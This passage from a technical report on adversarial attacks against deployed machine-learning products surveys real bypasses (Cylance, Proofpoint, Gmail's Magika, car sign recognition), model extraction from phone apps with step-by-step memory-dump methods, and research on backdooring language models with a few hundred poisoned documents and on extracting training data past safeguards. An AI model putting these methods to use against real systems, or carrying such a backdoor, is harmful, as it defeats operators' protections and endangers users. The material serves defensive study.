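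BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. To fix it, BlackBerry added a check for manipulated features to the code that reads files, added a check to the model for features with too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) dates the patch to 21 July, three days after the disclosure, and reports that the bypass had worked on only 50% of files in Cylance's own tests. Cylance and the researchers who disclosed the bypass probably tested different files, but even 50% would be a serious failure against an attack that takes almost no effort.

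Some evidence suggests that the fix worked. BlackBerry commissioned a test from the testing company SE Labs, which altered common malware with the same technique and others. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the updated product detected every altered version. But Skylight Cyber reported in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution, because the remaining features almost certainly still left attackers enough freedom to evade detection.

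Finding this attack took skilled people and a copy of the product, but anyone with the list of text could then use it by adding the text to a file. Once one person extracts and publishes such a secret, it no longer protects the product, even against unskilled attackers. The researchers also had the entire network and could have computed gradients, but found it easier to look for a mistake.

### Scores in Proofpoint's mail headers

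Proofpoint's spam filter wrote details of its scoring into each email's header, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. An outsider could read these details by writing to a non-existent address at a company that used the filter. If the company's mail server returned the message, the header came back with it.

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, collected scored messages and trained a copy of the scoring model on them. This attack, called model extraction, required none of Proofpoint's code, parameters or training data. The copy showed them which words improved a message's score. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, states that they used this to get malicious emails past the live system, but gives no success rate. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, states only that an attacker could write emails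 that score better, with the aim of getting them delivered.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the vulnerability's severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company objected that the copied score was an intermediate result that did not directly decide what to block. It added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers used a second detection engine with a separate, constantly changing model for each recipient. These are good reasons to doubt that the copy reliably predicted the final decision, but Proofpoint published no measurements of how quickly such a copy becomes outdated.

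Its main recommendation was to reject mail to non-existent addresses before it reaches the customer's server, so that no scores come back. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which Proofpoint said did not make the filter less effective.

### Models taken from a phone and a car

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short code, giving similar photos the same code. A developer found NeuralHash in a version of the operating system already on people's phones, extracted the model and explained how to rebuild it. Within hours, other people used the model's parameters to make two unrelated pictures with the same code. The same access would let someone alter an illegal picture so that its code no longer matched.

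Apple replied that this was not the final version, and that a second, secret check on its servers and a human reviewer would examine any matches. It postponed the system after strong criticism over privacy and abandoned it in 2022 without launching it, so nobody could measure how often attacks would succeed against the complete application. The second check might have stopped false alarms, but it could not have caught altered pictures that the phone had failed to match.

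Tencent's Keen Security Lab published its work on Tesla's Autopilot in March 2019. The team had broken into the driving computer of a Model S, so it could study the software and the neural networks. Tesla's cars detect rain with a camera, and the team switched on the windscreen wipers by displaying a computed image on a screen in front of the car. In another test, three small stickers on the road made Autopilot detect a lane that did not exist and steer towards oncoming traffic. The team demonstrated both attacks but did not measure their success rates. Tesla had already fixed the flaw that gave the team access, and replied that drivers could take over at any time.

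### Gmail's malware scanner

The best measurement of how much secrecy protects a product comes from Gmail. When someone sends an attachment, Gmail first runs a fast check for known malware. Other programs, including a neural network called Magika, then identify the file type and pass the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. If an attacker makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to the wrong scanner, and the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

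Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, attacked Magika in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025). Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail used the same parameters, so the researchers could compute gradients for the real model. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers adapted the gradient-guided search used on text to replace bytes instead of words, and altered only bytes that the file doesn't need to work, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file formats.

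Getting malware through all of Gmail's checks was harder. The researchers chose a malicious PDF that common antivirus scanners did not recognise and changed it to mislead older file-type detectors as well. They also had to remove the ".pdf" extension, because Gmail sends files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail then delivered the file to another of their accounts, and it opened normally on a computer running Ubuntu. This was a single example, done with the Gmail team's permission. Many recipients might not open a file without an extension.

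The team then tested what would happen if Google kept its own version of the model secret. The attacker still knew Magika's design and training code and had similar data, but had to train substitute models.

| What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|
| The real parameters | 90% success with 5 changed bytes |
| One substitute, trained separately | 35% with 10 bytes |
| Many substitutes, attacked together | Close to the attack with the real parameters |
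| Up to 4,096 substitutes, without knowing exactly which bytes the model reads | Above 90% |
| 512 substitutes, without knowing a secret key used in preprocessing | 20% with 50 bytes |

Secret parameters thus considerably hindered an attacker with one substitute model, but not one who had the resources to train many. Secret preprocessing also failed when the possibilities were few enough for the attacker to cover. An attacker could narrow them down by sending test files.

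The defence in the last row scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before they reach the network. Google trained the network on bytes scrambled with the same secret key. There are far too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all, and substitutes trained with other keys resemble the real model much less. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

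This is good evidence that a secret can protect an application's decisions, even when the attacker has the training code and similar data. Unlike a company's whole codebase, the key is short and the company can replace it, although doing so means retraining the model. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who obtained the new parameters and the key, or who could send enough queries, could still succeed. Criminals can also exceed the 50-byte figure, since they can often change thousands of bytes without damaging a file.

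### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that attackers with no inside knowledge consistently fooled the sign recognition of one commercial car, using printed signs in real driving conditions. A later, larger study found that such attacks usually fail.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers used stickers designed to stop a car from recognising a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign. They made the stickers with three published methods, applying each to two public object detectors as substitutes for the cars' own systems. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker, and the researchers tested each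 combination in three drives.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Overall, 6.67% of the combinations worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two that worked were both against the stop sign on the same car, and they succeeded on all three drives. The researchers reported this to the manufacturer but did not name the company publicly. FTE had the best results in its original paper, including a success on a commercial car, but failed every time here. Success against one model is therefore a poor predictor of success against another.

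Part of the explanation may lie outside the neural network. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory until they had driven past its position, even if the sign had been gone for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If an attack works with probability p at each of n independent moments, it succeeds overall with probability

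pⁿ

With ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign on only 35% of drives, and one that works half the time almost never hides it. For a fake sign, more moments help the attacker because one recognition is enough. The probability of success is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 99.9% for p = 0.5 and n = 10. Real moments are not independent, since the view changes little from one to the next, so the actual differences are smaller.

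Wang and colleagues recalculated older results with this memory taken into account. Some hiding attacks had reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90%. These rates fell to 6.6% or less even when the attacker had the model's parameters, so stealing the model would not have made these attacks work.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks. The one car without it recognised the stop sign despite every sticker, and the car that was fooled by two of the attacks had it. Many of the attacks more likely failed because the public detectors were poor substitutes for the cars' own models. The researchers also tested only on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, and they had to rebuild the three attacks because nobody had published the code.

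### What criminals do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that involved computing gradients. The database includes the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, but those were demonstrations by researchers.

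Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, the team found tricks that had been known for decades.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the same collection as more than 9,000 phishing sites that evaded a commercial detector, and takes it as evidence that criminals have begun to use adversarial techniques. That overstates the result, because a page sent to a human for checking has not yet got past the company. It also isn't clear how many pages were designed to mislead a detector, as some may simply have been new. The pages do show that phishers can cause trouble for a detector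 without knowing its parameters, features or code.

A phisher has little reason to compute gradients if making many different pages and seeing which ones evade detection takes less effort. The results of a 2021 contest in evading a phishing detector fit this explanation. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winner was the last, so the extra queries may have saved working time. Researchers usually count queries and ignore the attacker's time, which may matter more.

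Layered defences make gradients less useful too. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a system of several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block attacks that involve many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. An attacker has to get past all the layers and does not receive an immediate answer, so computing a gradient for one of the models would solve only a small part of the problem.

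This helps explain both sets of results. The stickers had to fool a car at every moment without first being tested on it, so even small differences between that car and the substitute could ruin the attack. Phishers don't need such precision because they can make many attempts and accept that most will fail. In Gmail, computing gradients was worthwhile because the parameters were public and changing a few bytes could keep a file from reaching a much better scanner.

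The evidence that criminals do not compute gradients is still weak. Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute them and answered that they could not yet prove it. Successful attacks may go unnoticed, companies have little reason to publicise them, and it is rarely possible to tell from an altered file how its author chose the changes.

More recent papers report much the same. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were very few cases of real adversaries using gradients to harm a product. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such an attack on systems that detect intruders in computer networks, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than on a new search. The 2026 attacks on commercial multimodal models described earlier were also the work of researchers. AI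 agents have made such attacks easier to develop since 2022, so the lack of criminal cases so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

### Which attacks needed inside knowledge

| Application | What the attackers knew | Where they got it | Did they need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's phishing filter | Weights, most features and rules | The installed browser | No, scores were enough. Those also came from the installed browser. |
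| Cylance's antivirus | Features, exceptions, scoring function | The installed product | Probably to find the right text, but not to use it. |
| Proofpoint's mail filter | Scores | Returned emails | They needed the scores, but no code, parameters or training data. |
| Apple's NeuralHash | Parameters | The operating system | They used them for the published attack. Nobody could test the complete application. |
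| Tesla's Autopilot | Software and models | A car they had broken into | Unclear. |
| Gmail's file-type detector | Parameters | Google's public release | No, but without them they needed many substitutes. |
| Commercial cars in the NDSS study | Nothing from inside | – | 28 of 30 combinations failed without it. |
| Phishing pages from July 2022 | Apparently nothing | – | No, at least to make the detector unsure. |

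Cylance is the hardest case to judge. Inside knowledge saved the researchers a lot of searching, because the list of exceptions led them to the game. But someone who saw only the scores might eventually have tried adding text from popular harmless programs, much as spammers add harmless words to their emails.

The attackers all got their knowledge from products on their own computers, phones or cars, from a public release, or from the application's answers. None of them broke into the operator's servers to get it, and none of the attacks required the operator's training data. For these products, protecting the dataset and the code repository would have made little difference as long as customers received the model itself or could read its exact scores.

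## Keeping datasets, source code and model files from attackers

If a bank runs its fraud detector on its own servers and shows customers only a decision, an attacker can learn little about the model from outside and may try to get the data, code or parameters directly. Recent leaks from AI companies had ordinary causes, such as a packaging mistake or a break-in at a supplier, and most of the controls against them come from general IT security.

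### Papers, job adverts and documentation

Companies give away some of the information themselves. PDFrate's makers published two thirds of its features, and Skylight Cyber learned how Cylance's product worked partly from patents and public talks. A job advert gives a smaller hint, but if an insurer asks for experience with a particular public image model, a fraudster can guess that the insurer's forgery detector uses that model.

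Many companies take a ready-made network and retrain only part of it on their own data. The name of this base model is probably more useful to an attacker than a general description of the architecture. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that identifies the public network behind a phone app and computes adversarial examples on a similar model. It succeeded against 38 of 53 real Android apps. Those attackers could examine the model inside the app, but for a model on a server they would need another way to find out which base model was used.

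Documentation can also help an attacker imitate code that never leaves the operator's servers. In *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, Zorz (2026) reports that the security firm Intezer used AI agents to build a server compatible with Slack's workplace chat app. The agents relied on Slack's documentation and the real app's network traffic.

To limit such leaks, a reviewer can check each text before publication, keep what the application does and how accurate it is, and remove feature lists, thresholds, exceptions and the name of the base model. Review does not help with patents that are already public. Customers also need some documentation to use the product, and the law requires certain disclosures.

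### Packages, storage and code repositories

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released a version of its programming assistant Claude Code that exposed the program's full source code. The installation package contained a source map, a debugging file that links the compact code customers receive to the original. According to the security company Trend Micro, the file exposed about 512,000 lines of code. The tool that built the package creates source maps by default, and the project's list of files to leave out did not cover them. Trend Micro also reports that the corresponding build files were in an online storage folder that anyone could open.

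InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that copies of the code appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. Withdrawing the package therefore could not undo the leak. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic blamed human error and told reporters that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leaked code was for the program that runs on the user's computer. The package did not contain the parameters of the Claude models, which run on servers.

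NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that Anthropic had fixed a similar exposure in 2025, but it happened again. A list of permitted files is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it keeps out anything unexpected, including files that someone forgot to forbid and new kinds of files created by a tool. The build system can also unpack every finished package and stop the release if it finds source maps, model files or training data.

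Secret scanning programs search each change to the code for passwords and access keys, preferably before the change reaches the shared repository. This protects datasets and model files indirectly, since a key in the code may open the storage that holds them. If a key has already reached the repository, the company has to revoke it, because deleting the line leaves the key in the version history.

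Secret scanning would probably not have prevented the Claude Code leak, because ordinary source code does not look like a password. A scanner that reads only text also misses secrets in images. ReversingLabs' *AI coding agents expose developer screenshots on GitHub repos* describes agents that published developers' screenshots, including many sensitive documents. It recommends keeping an inventory of what these agents can access and publish.

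### Exposed model servers

Some companies run a model on a server that anyone on the internet can reach, often without knowing it. In 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find models or configuration files, or to test stolen access keys.

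One group sent the decoy complete instructions for an AI agent to find other targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, all at the server owner's expense. The case is evidence of stolen computing power, but Symantec did not report that a model file was stolen. An exposed server lets an attacker send queries without an account, and stolen credentials may give access to the training data. Some server programs also accept commands to copy or replace a model.

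The operator can put the server on an internal network, require a login and regularly scan its own internet addresses from outside. A login does not stop someone with a stolen key. The attackers also targeted hastily set up test systems, which are easy to leave out of an inventory.

### Suppliers and insiders

Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026, attackers broke in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor because the attackers might also have obtained the training methods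 of leading AI companies, though this was not publicly confirmed.

An operator can reduce such losses by giving each supplier only the data it needs, removing names and account numbers first, and requiring the supplier to delete its copy when the work is done. But the operator usually has no access to the supplier's logs and cannot easily check that the copy is gone.

Employees can leak information too. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from confidential files into a notes app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Copying the text instead of uploading the original files helped Ding avoid immediate detection by Google's systems.

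In January 2024, the parameters of a language model from the French company Mistral also appeared online without permission. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked them.

### Controls inside the operator's systems

The insurer with the fraud scorer could use these controls:

| Control | In practice | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of every copy of the claims data, code and model file, including backups and test systems, with a responsible person for each | It misses copies that nobody reported. |
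| Least-privilege access | People and programs can open only what their work requires. Someone who labels claims sees one batch and never the weights. | Somebody must have access to the weights, and an attacker can steal that person's account. |
| Separate training and production | The public website has no connection to the machines that hold the old claims. Only the finished model moves across. | The model file still ends up on the production side. |
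| Encryption in storage and transit | A stolen disk or an intercepted transfer is useless without the key. | Anyone using an authorised account gets the decrypted data. The server also has to decrypt the model to run it. |
| Access logs | The system records who opened which file and raises an alarm if someone downloads the whole dataset. | The alarm may come after the copying, and someone has to respond to it. |
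| Shorter retention | The insurer deletes old claims once it no longer needs them for training, testing or legal reasons. | The model keeps what it learned from them. |

To protect the application's decisions, the operator should secure the model file first, because the parameters usually help an attacker most. The file is also often the easiest item to steal. The insurer's scorer consists of five numbers, which an employee could remember. ResNet-50 is about 100 MB and takes eight seconds to transfer at 100 megabits per second. A one-terabyte language model would take 22 hours at that speed. Limiting outgoing traffic therefore gives the operator time to notice the theft of a very large model, but hardly helps with a typical fraud or malware detector.

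### Training data in the model's answers

A language model can reveal training data through its answers, even if nobody breaks into the database. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions, it began to output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They collected more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of queries. In early 2026, *Extracting books from production language models* reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter book after researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

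A classifier that returns only a score cannot reproduce a document in this way. But an attacker who already has a particular claim may be able to tell whether the insurer trained on it, because models are often more confident about examples from their training data. This is called membership inference. *MirageNet* (2026), a scheme for protecting models on customers' devices, assumes that attackers may get part of the training data through membership inference and other methods. That seems pessimistic for a classifier, since membership inference only confirms records that the attacker already has or can guess.

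Operators can remove duplicates from the training data, because models memorise repeated text more easily, and can block answers that match it. Differential privacy goes further by limiting how much any one record can influence the model. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, a training method A must satisfy

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ eᵇ · P(A(D′) ∈ S)

for every set S of possible models. The privacy budget b is usually written ε, the letter used here for the perturbation budget. With b = 2, adding or removing one claim can make a particular outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. With b = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, which is a weak guarantee on paper, although real attacks usually achieve much less. In practice, the definition also allows a tiny probability that the limit does not hold.

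The usual training method works like this:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each training example in a batch.
2. Shorten every gradient that exceeds a fixed length.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise in proportion to that length.
4. Adjust the parameters using the noisy total.

The noise hides the small effect of any one example, but it also hides useful detail, especially about rare cases. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reported 81.4% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a privacy budget of 8 and no additional data, compared with over 95% for ordinary training. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters and a budget of 2. Google said its abilities were similar to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

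Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset well, but it adds little protection against adversarial examples. It hides whether a particular claim was in the data, while the fraudster wants to learn general patterns, for example that more past claims raise the score. The model has to retain these patterns to be useful. A fraudster who obtains the parameters of a differentially private scorer can calculate its gradient in the usual way.

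### Stopping changes to data, code and parameters

An attacker who can change the insurer's model file does not need an adversarial example. Lowering the bias from −1 to −2 reduces the log-odds of every claim by 1, so the log-odds of the fraudulent claim from the earlier example fall from 0.7 to −0.3 and the claim passes. Confidentiality controls may not prevent this, because an attacker may be able to replace a file they cannot read.

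A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly gives a different code, so the production server can compare the model's checksum with the expected one before loading it. If the expected checksum is in the same folder as the model, an intruder can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The training team signs the checksum with a private key, and the server checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to create signatures. An intruder who steals the private key can still sign a manipulated model.

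Pinning a software library to a known version and checksum keeps out a compromised update until somebody approves the new version, but it does not help if the approved version is already compromised.

Checksums and signatures don't keep a file's contents secret, so anyone who can open a signed model can read its weights. Publishing a checksum can even reveal a secret if it has few enough possible values for an attacker to try, as with the hashed features in Chrome's phishing filter.

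They also cannot tell whether data was harmful when it arrived. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed how few planted documents an attacker may need. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the finished model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

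The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough for every model size. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same pattern appeared in an experiment that poisoned the later training of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller public model, to make it answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the language from English to German.

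The figure of 250 applies only to a simple backdoor in models far smaller than the best current ones. A hidden instruction to approve certain insurance claims might need more or fewer examples. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a small number of bad documents can do harm even in a large dataset. The attacker did not need to read the rest of the data, so keeping it secret would not have prevented the attack.

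A provenance record lists where each item came from, who changed it and when. If a source later proves untrustworthy, the operator can use the record to find and remove everything from that source, then retrain the model. The record does not detect poisoned data by itself. The operator can also accept data only from known sources and inspect samples, but random samples will almost certainly miss 250 bad documents among many millions.

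### Models inside phone apps

When a company puts a model in an app, every customer gets a copy. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) had not encrypted their models, so anyone could download the app, unpack it and take the model. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models protected them, compared with 66% in one Chinese store.

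Encrypting the file is not enough because the phone has to decrypt it to run the model. The researchers used this in a deliberately simple attack:

1. Unpack the app and look for machine-learning libraries and model files.
2. Measure how random each file's contents are, since encrypted files look almost completely random.
3. Run the app on a phone they controlled and use the feature that needs the model.
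4. Copy the decrypted model from memory, usually just before the app released that memory.
5. Check that the copy is a valid model.

Researchers selected 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models but could get the model to run in only 29, partly because some apps required a local bank account. They extracted the model from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper reports 66%). Suppliers had sold the same models to many customers, so the 18 extracted models affected 347 apps.

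Extra layers of protection did not stop the attack. One lending app encrypted each model and then encrypted an archive containing several of them, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. A malware detector encrypted its list of more than a thousand features instead of its model, but the researchers intercepted the decryption and recovered the list.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies and heard back from five. Two replied that they had no practical way to protect their models.

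The survey is old, and 29 apps are too few for a precise estimate. Later results are mixed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that took 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps and found that methods for copying models from memory often failed on real apps, despite working in the laboratory. The review also describes DeMistify, an automated tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). Reusing a model through the app's own code may be easier than extracting a complete copy, because the attacker does not have to understand the file format.

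A model extracted from an app usually lacks the functions for computing gradients, because the app only needs the model's outputs. According to Huang and colleagues, a tool called REOM converts such models back into a form that supports gradients. Compiling the model into program code is not a reliable defence either. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that one method recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy, and that attacks computed on the recovered copies cut the models' accuracy by an average of 88.65%.

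Huang and colleagues argue that such attacks are harder in practice, because the phone's user normally controls what the camera sees. That is a good objection when the attacker wants to fool someone else's phone, but it does not apply when the user is the attacker. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and lending apps with models on the phone, some of which check an applicant's face against an identity card. A dishonest applicant can study the model beforehand and choose what to show the camera.

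### Obfuscation

Obfuscation makes a program or model hard to understand without changing what it does. A tool might rename the layers of a network, add useless ones or hide the weights outside the usual file. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) describes a way to move the weights from the model file into the compiled code that runs the model. An attacker then can't read them with a standard tool and has to analyse the compiled program.

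Models retrained from a public model are harder to disguise. Retraining often changes the weights only slightly, so each group of weights, treated as a vector, keeps almost the same direction. Simple obfuscation may reorder or rescale the groups but leave those directions recognisable. An attacker can then compare them with the public model, find the matching groups and reverse the obfuscation. Huang and colleagues describe an attack, ArrowMatch, that recovers private weights of language models this way.

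Better obfuscation may stop these attacks, but there is a limit to what it can achieve. The ideal would be a program that reveals nothing except its answers. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses two specially designed programs:

- The first returns a secret code if it receives a certain password, and otherwise returns zero.
- The second takes another program as input and reports whether that program returns the secret code for the password.

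Someone who can only send queries has practically no chance of guessing the password, so queries alone would not show that the two programs belong together. An attacker who has the code of both, however well obfuscated, can find this out by giving the first program to the second as input. The proof relies on unusual programs, so it does not show that a particular fraud detector is impossible to hide.

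Even perfect obfuscation would leave the attacker with a copy of the model to query without limit. *MirageNet* aims only to stop an attacker who has the full model from doing more than querying it and training an imitation. An attacker using their own device faces no charges or blocked accounts, and the operator does not see the attempts. If the device answers 100 queries per second, a typical HopSkipJump attack takes 36 seconds, and even the slowest label-only attack described earlier takes seven and a half hours.

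### Hardware enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor. It keeps its memory encrypted and is supposed to hide its contents even from the operating system. Before sending a model to an enclave, the owner can ask for an attestation, which is a statement that the expected software is running in a genuine enclave. The statement is signed with a key inside the processor.

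Speed is an obstacle to running models in an enclave on phones. Sun and colleagues found that 54% of apps with models used the phone's graphics processor, which the enclave could not easily use. Developers can instead put part of the model in the enclave, but the rest remains exposed. ArrowMatch was an attack on a model split this way.

Servers have more powerful enclaves, which also matter to companies that install a model on a customer's premises or rent computers from a cloud provider. Researchers broke several of these enclaves in autumn 2025. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on computers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires the attacker to place a small device between a memory module and its slot and to control the core of the operating system.

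The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. The researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including some attestation keys, by observing the encrypted memory traffic. An attacker with an attestation key can pretend that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave, and the model's owner may then send the model to it. The researchers also used stolen keys to run work outside the protection of Nvidia's graphics processors while still passing the attestation check.

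AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the scope of AMD's protection and that AMD plans no fix. The risk depends on where the computer is. In a well-guarded data centre, an attacker needs access to the building and the machine, so enclaves still offer useful protection against other tenants and most remote intruders. A customer who wants to copy a model from a server in their own office already has physical access and can usually control the operating system. The attacks were on server processors, so they do not show that phone enclaves have the same weakness.

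### AI agents that rebuild source code

Developers usually ship compiled programs, which contain machine instructions without the original names and comments. Turning these back into readable code used to take an expert days or months. In November 2026, Intezer published three examples of AI agents doing this work, on Slack's app, Apple's file manager Finder, and TinyTurla-NG, a program that spies use to control hacked computers.

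The spy program had the most precise results. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, and the compiled copy had 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Zorz notes that this figure measures similarity in how the programs are built, and that Intezer had to compare their behaviour separately.

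The rebuilt Slack app worked well enough for the researchers to add a new feature, automatic text completion. The rebuilt Finder still had gaps, for example in handling files stored online. These examples show that such reconstruction is possible, but Intezer did not publish how long the work took or what it cost.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi et al., 2026) measured more systematically how well protection works against AI agents. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 new programs that no model could have seen in training. The programs averaged almost 17,000 lines, and each version came with six tasks that required understanding it, such as decoding an unknown file format. The experts also created 44 ways to hinder analysis.

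With these protections, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and weaker models scored close to zero. GPT-6 Astra largely kept its score, and each point cost only 1.5 times as much. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Outside attackers would probably do worse, because Spence and colleagues tested Astra without a spending limit or the safeguards that may make the public version refuse such work. Attackers would also have to work out which of several attempts was correct.

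Large programs are still harder for AI models to reverse-engineer. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found that three AI models matched the best human on two small reverse-engineering tasks, while six others were much less consistent. It also examined several groups of real programs, 4,000 in total. Between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs in each group were too long for an AI model to read at once, even if it could take in a million tokens (words or word fragments). Agents can still read these programs in parts.

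Intezer recommends obfuscation and encryption to make the work harder. The security firm Quarkslab calls obfuscation a "cost multiplier" and argues that a program cannot keep its secrets if it contains everything needed to produce them. Against the strongest agents, the multiplier may now be small. Free tools also make the agents easier to use. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes one that connects them to standard analysis programs and has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub.

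Removing the names of functions and variables from a program takes little effort and still seems worthwhile. Spence and colleagues found that agents did considerably worse without these names, whereas the compiler's optimisations hardly affected the agents' performance. In an early version of one test program, an agent found a hidden function just by searching for its name, which the developers had left in as readable text.

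These results matter most for preprocessing code, feature lists and exceptions, which are often easier to exploit than the weights. An operator can protect them better by keeping them on a server. Intezer's agents could build a server that worked with Slack's app, but could not copy the original server's code. A fraudster who did the same with an insurer's app would get a server that accepts claims in the right format, but not the insurer's weights, threshold or exceptions.

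## Defences that do not rely on secrecy

An application's code, data and parameters can leak, and some attacks work without them. The operator therefore has to know how well the application would resist an attacker who already has all three.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Cryptographers now call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle. An army cannot keep a cipher device secret for long once many units carry it, but it can quickly change a short key.

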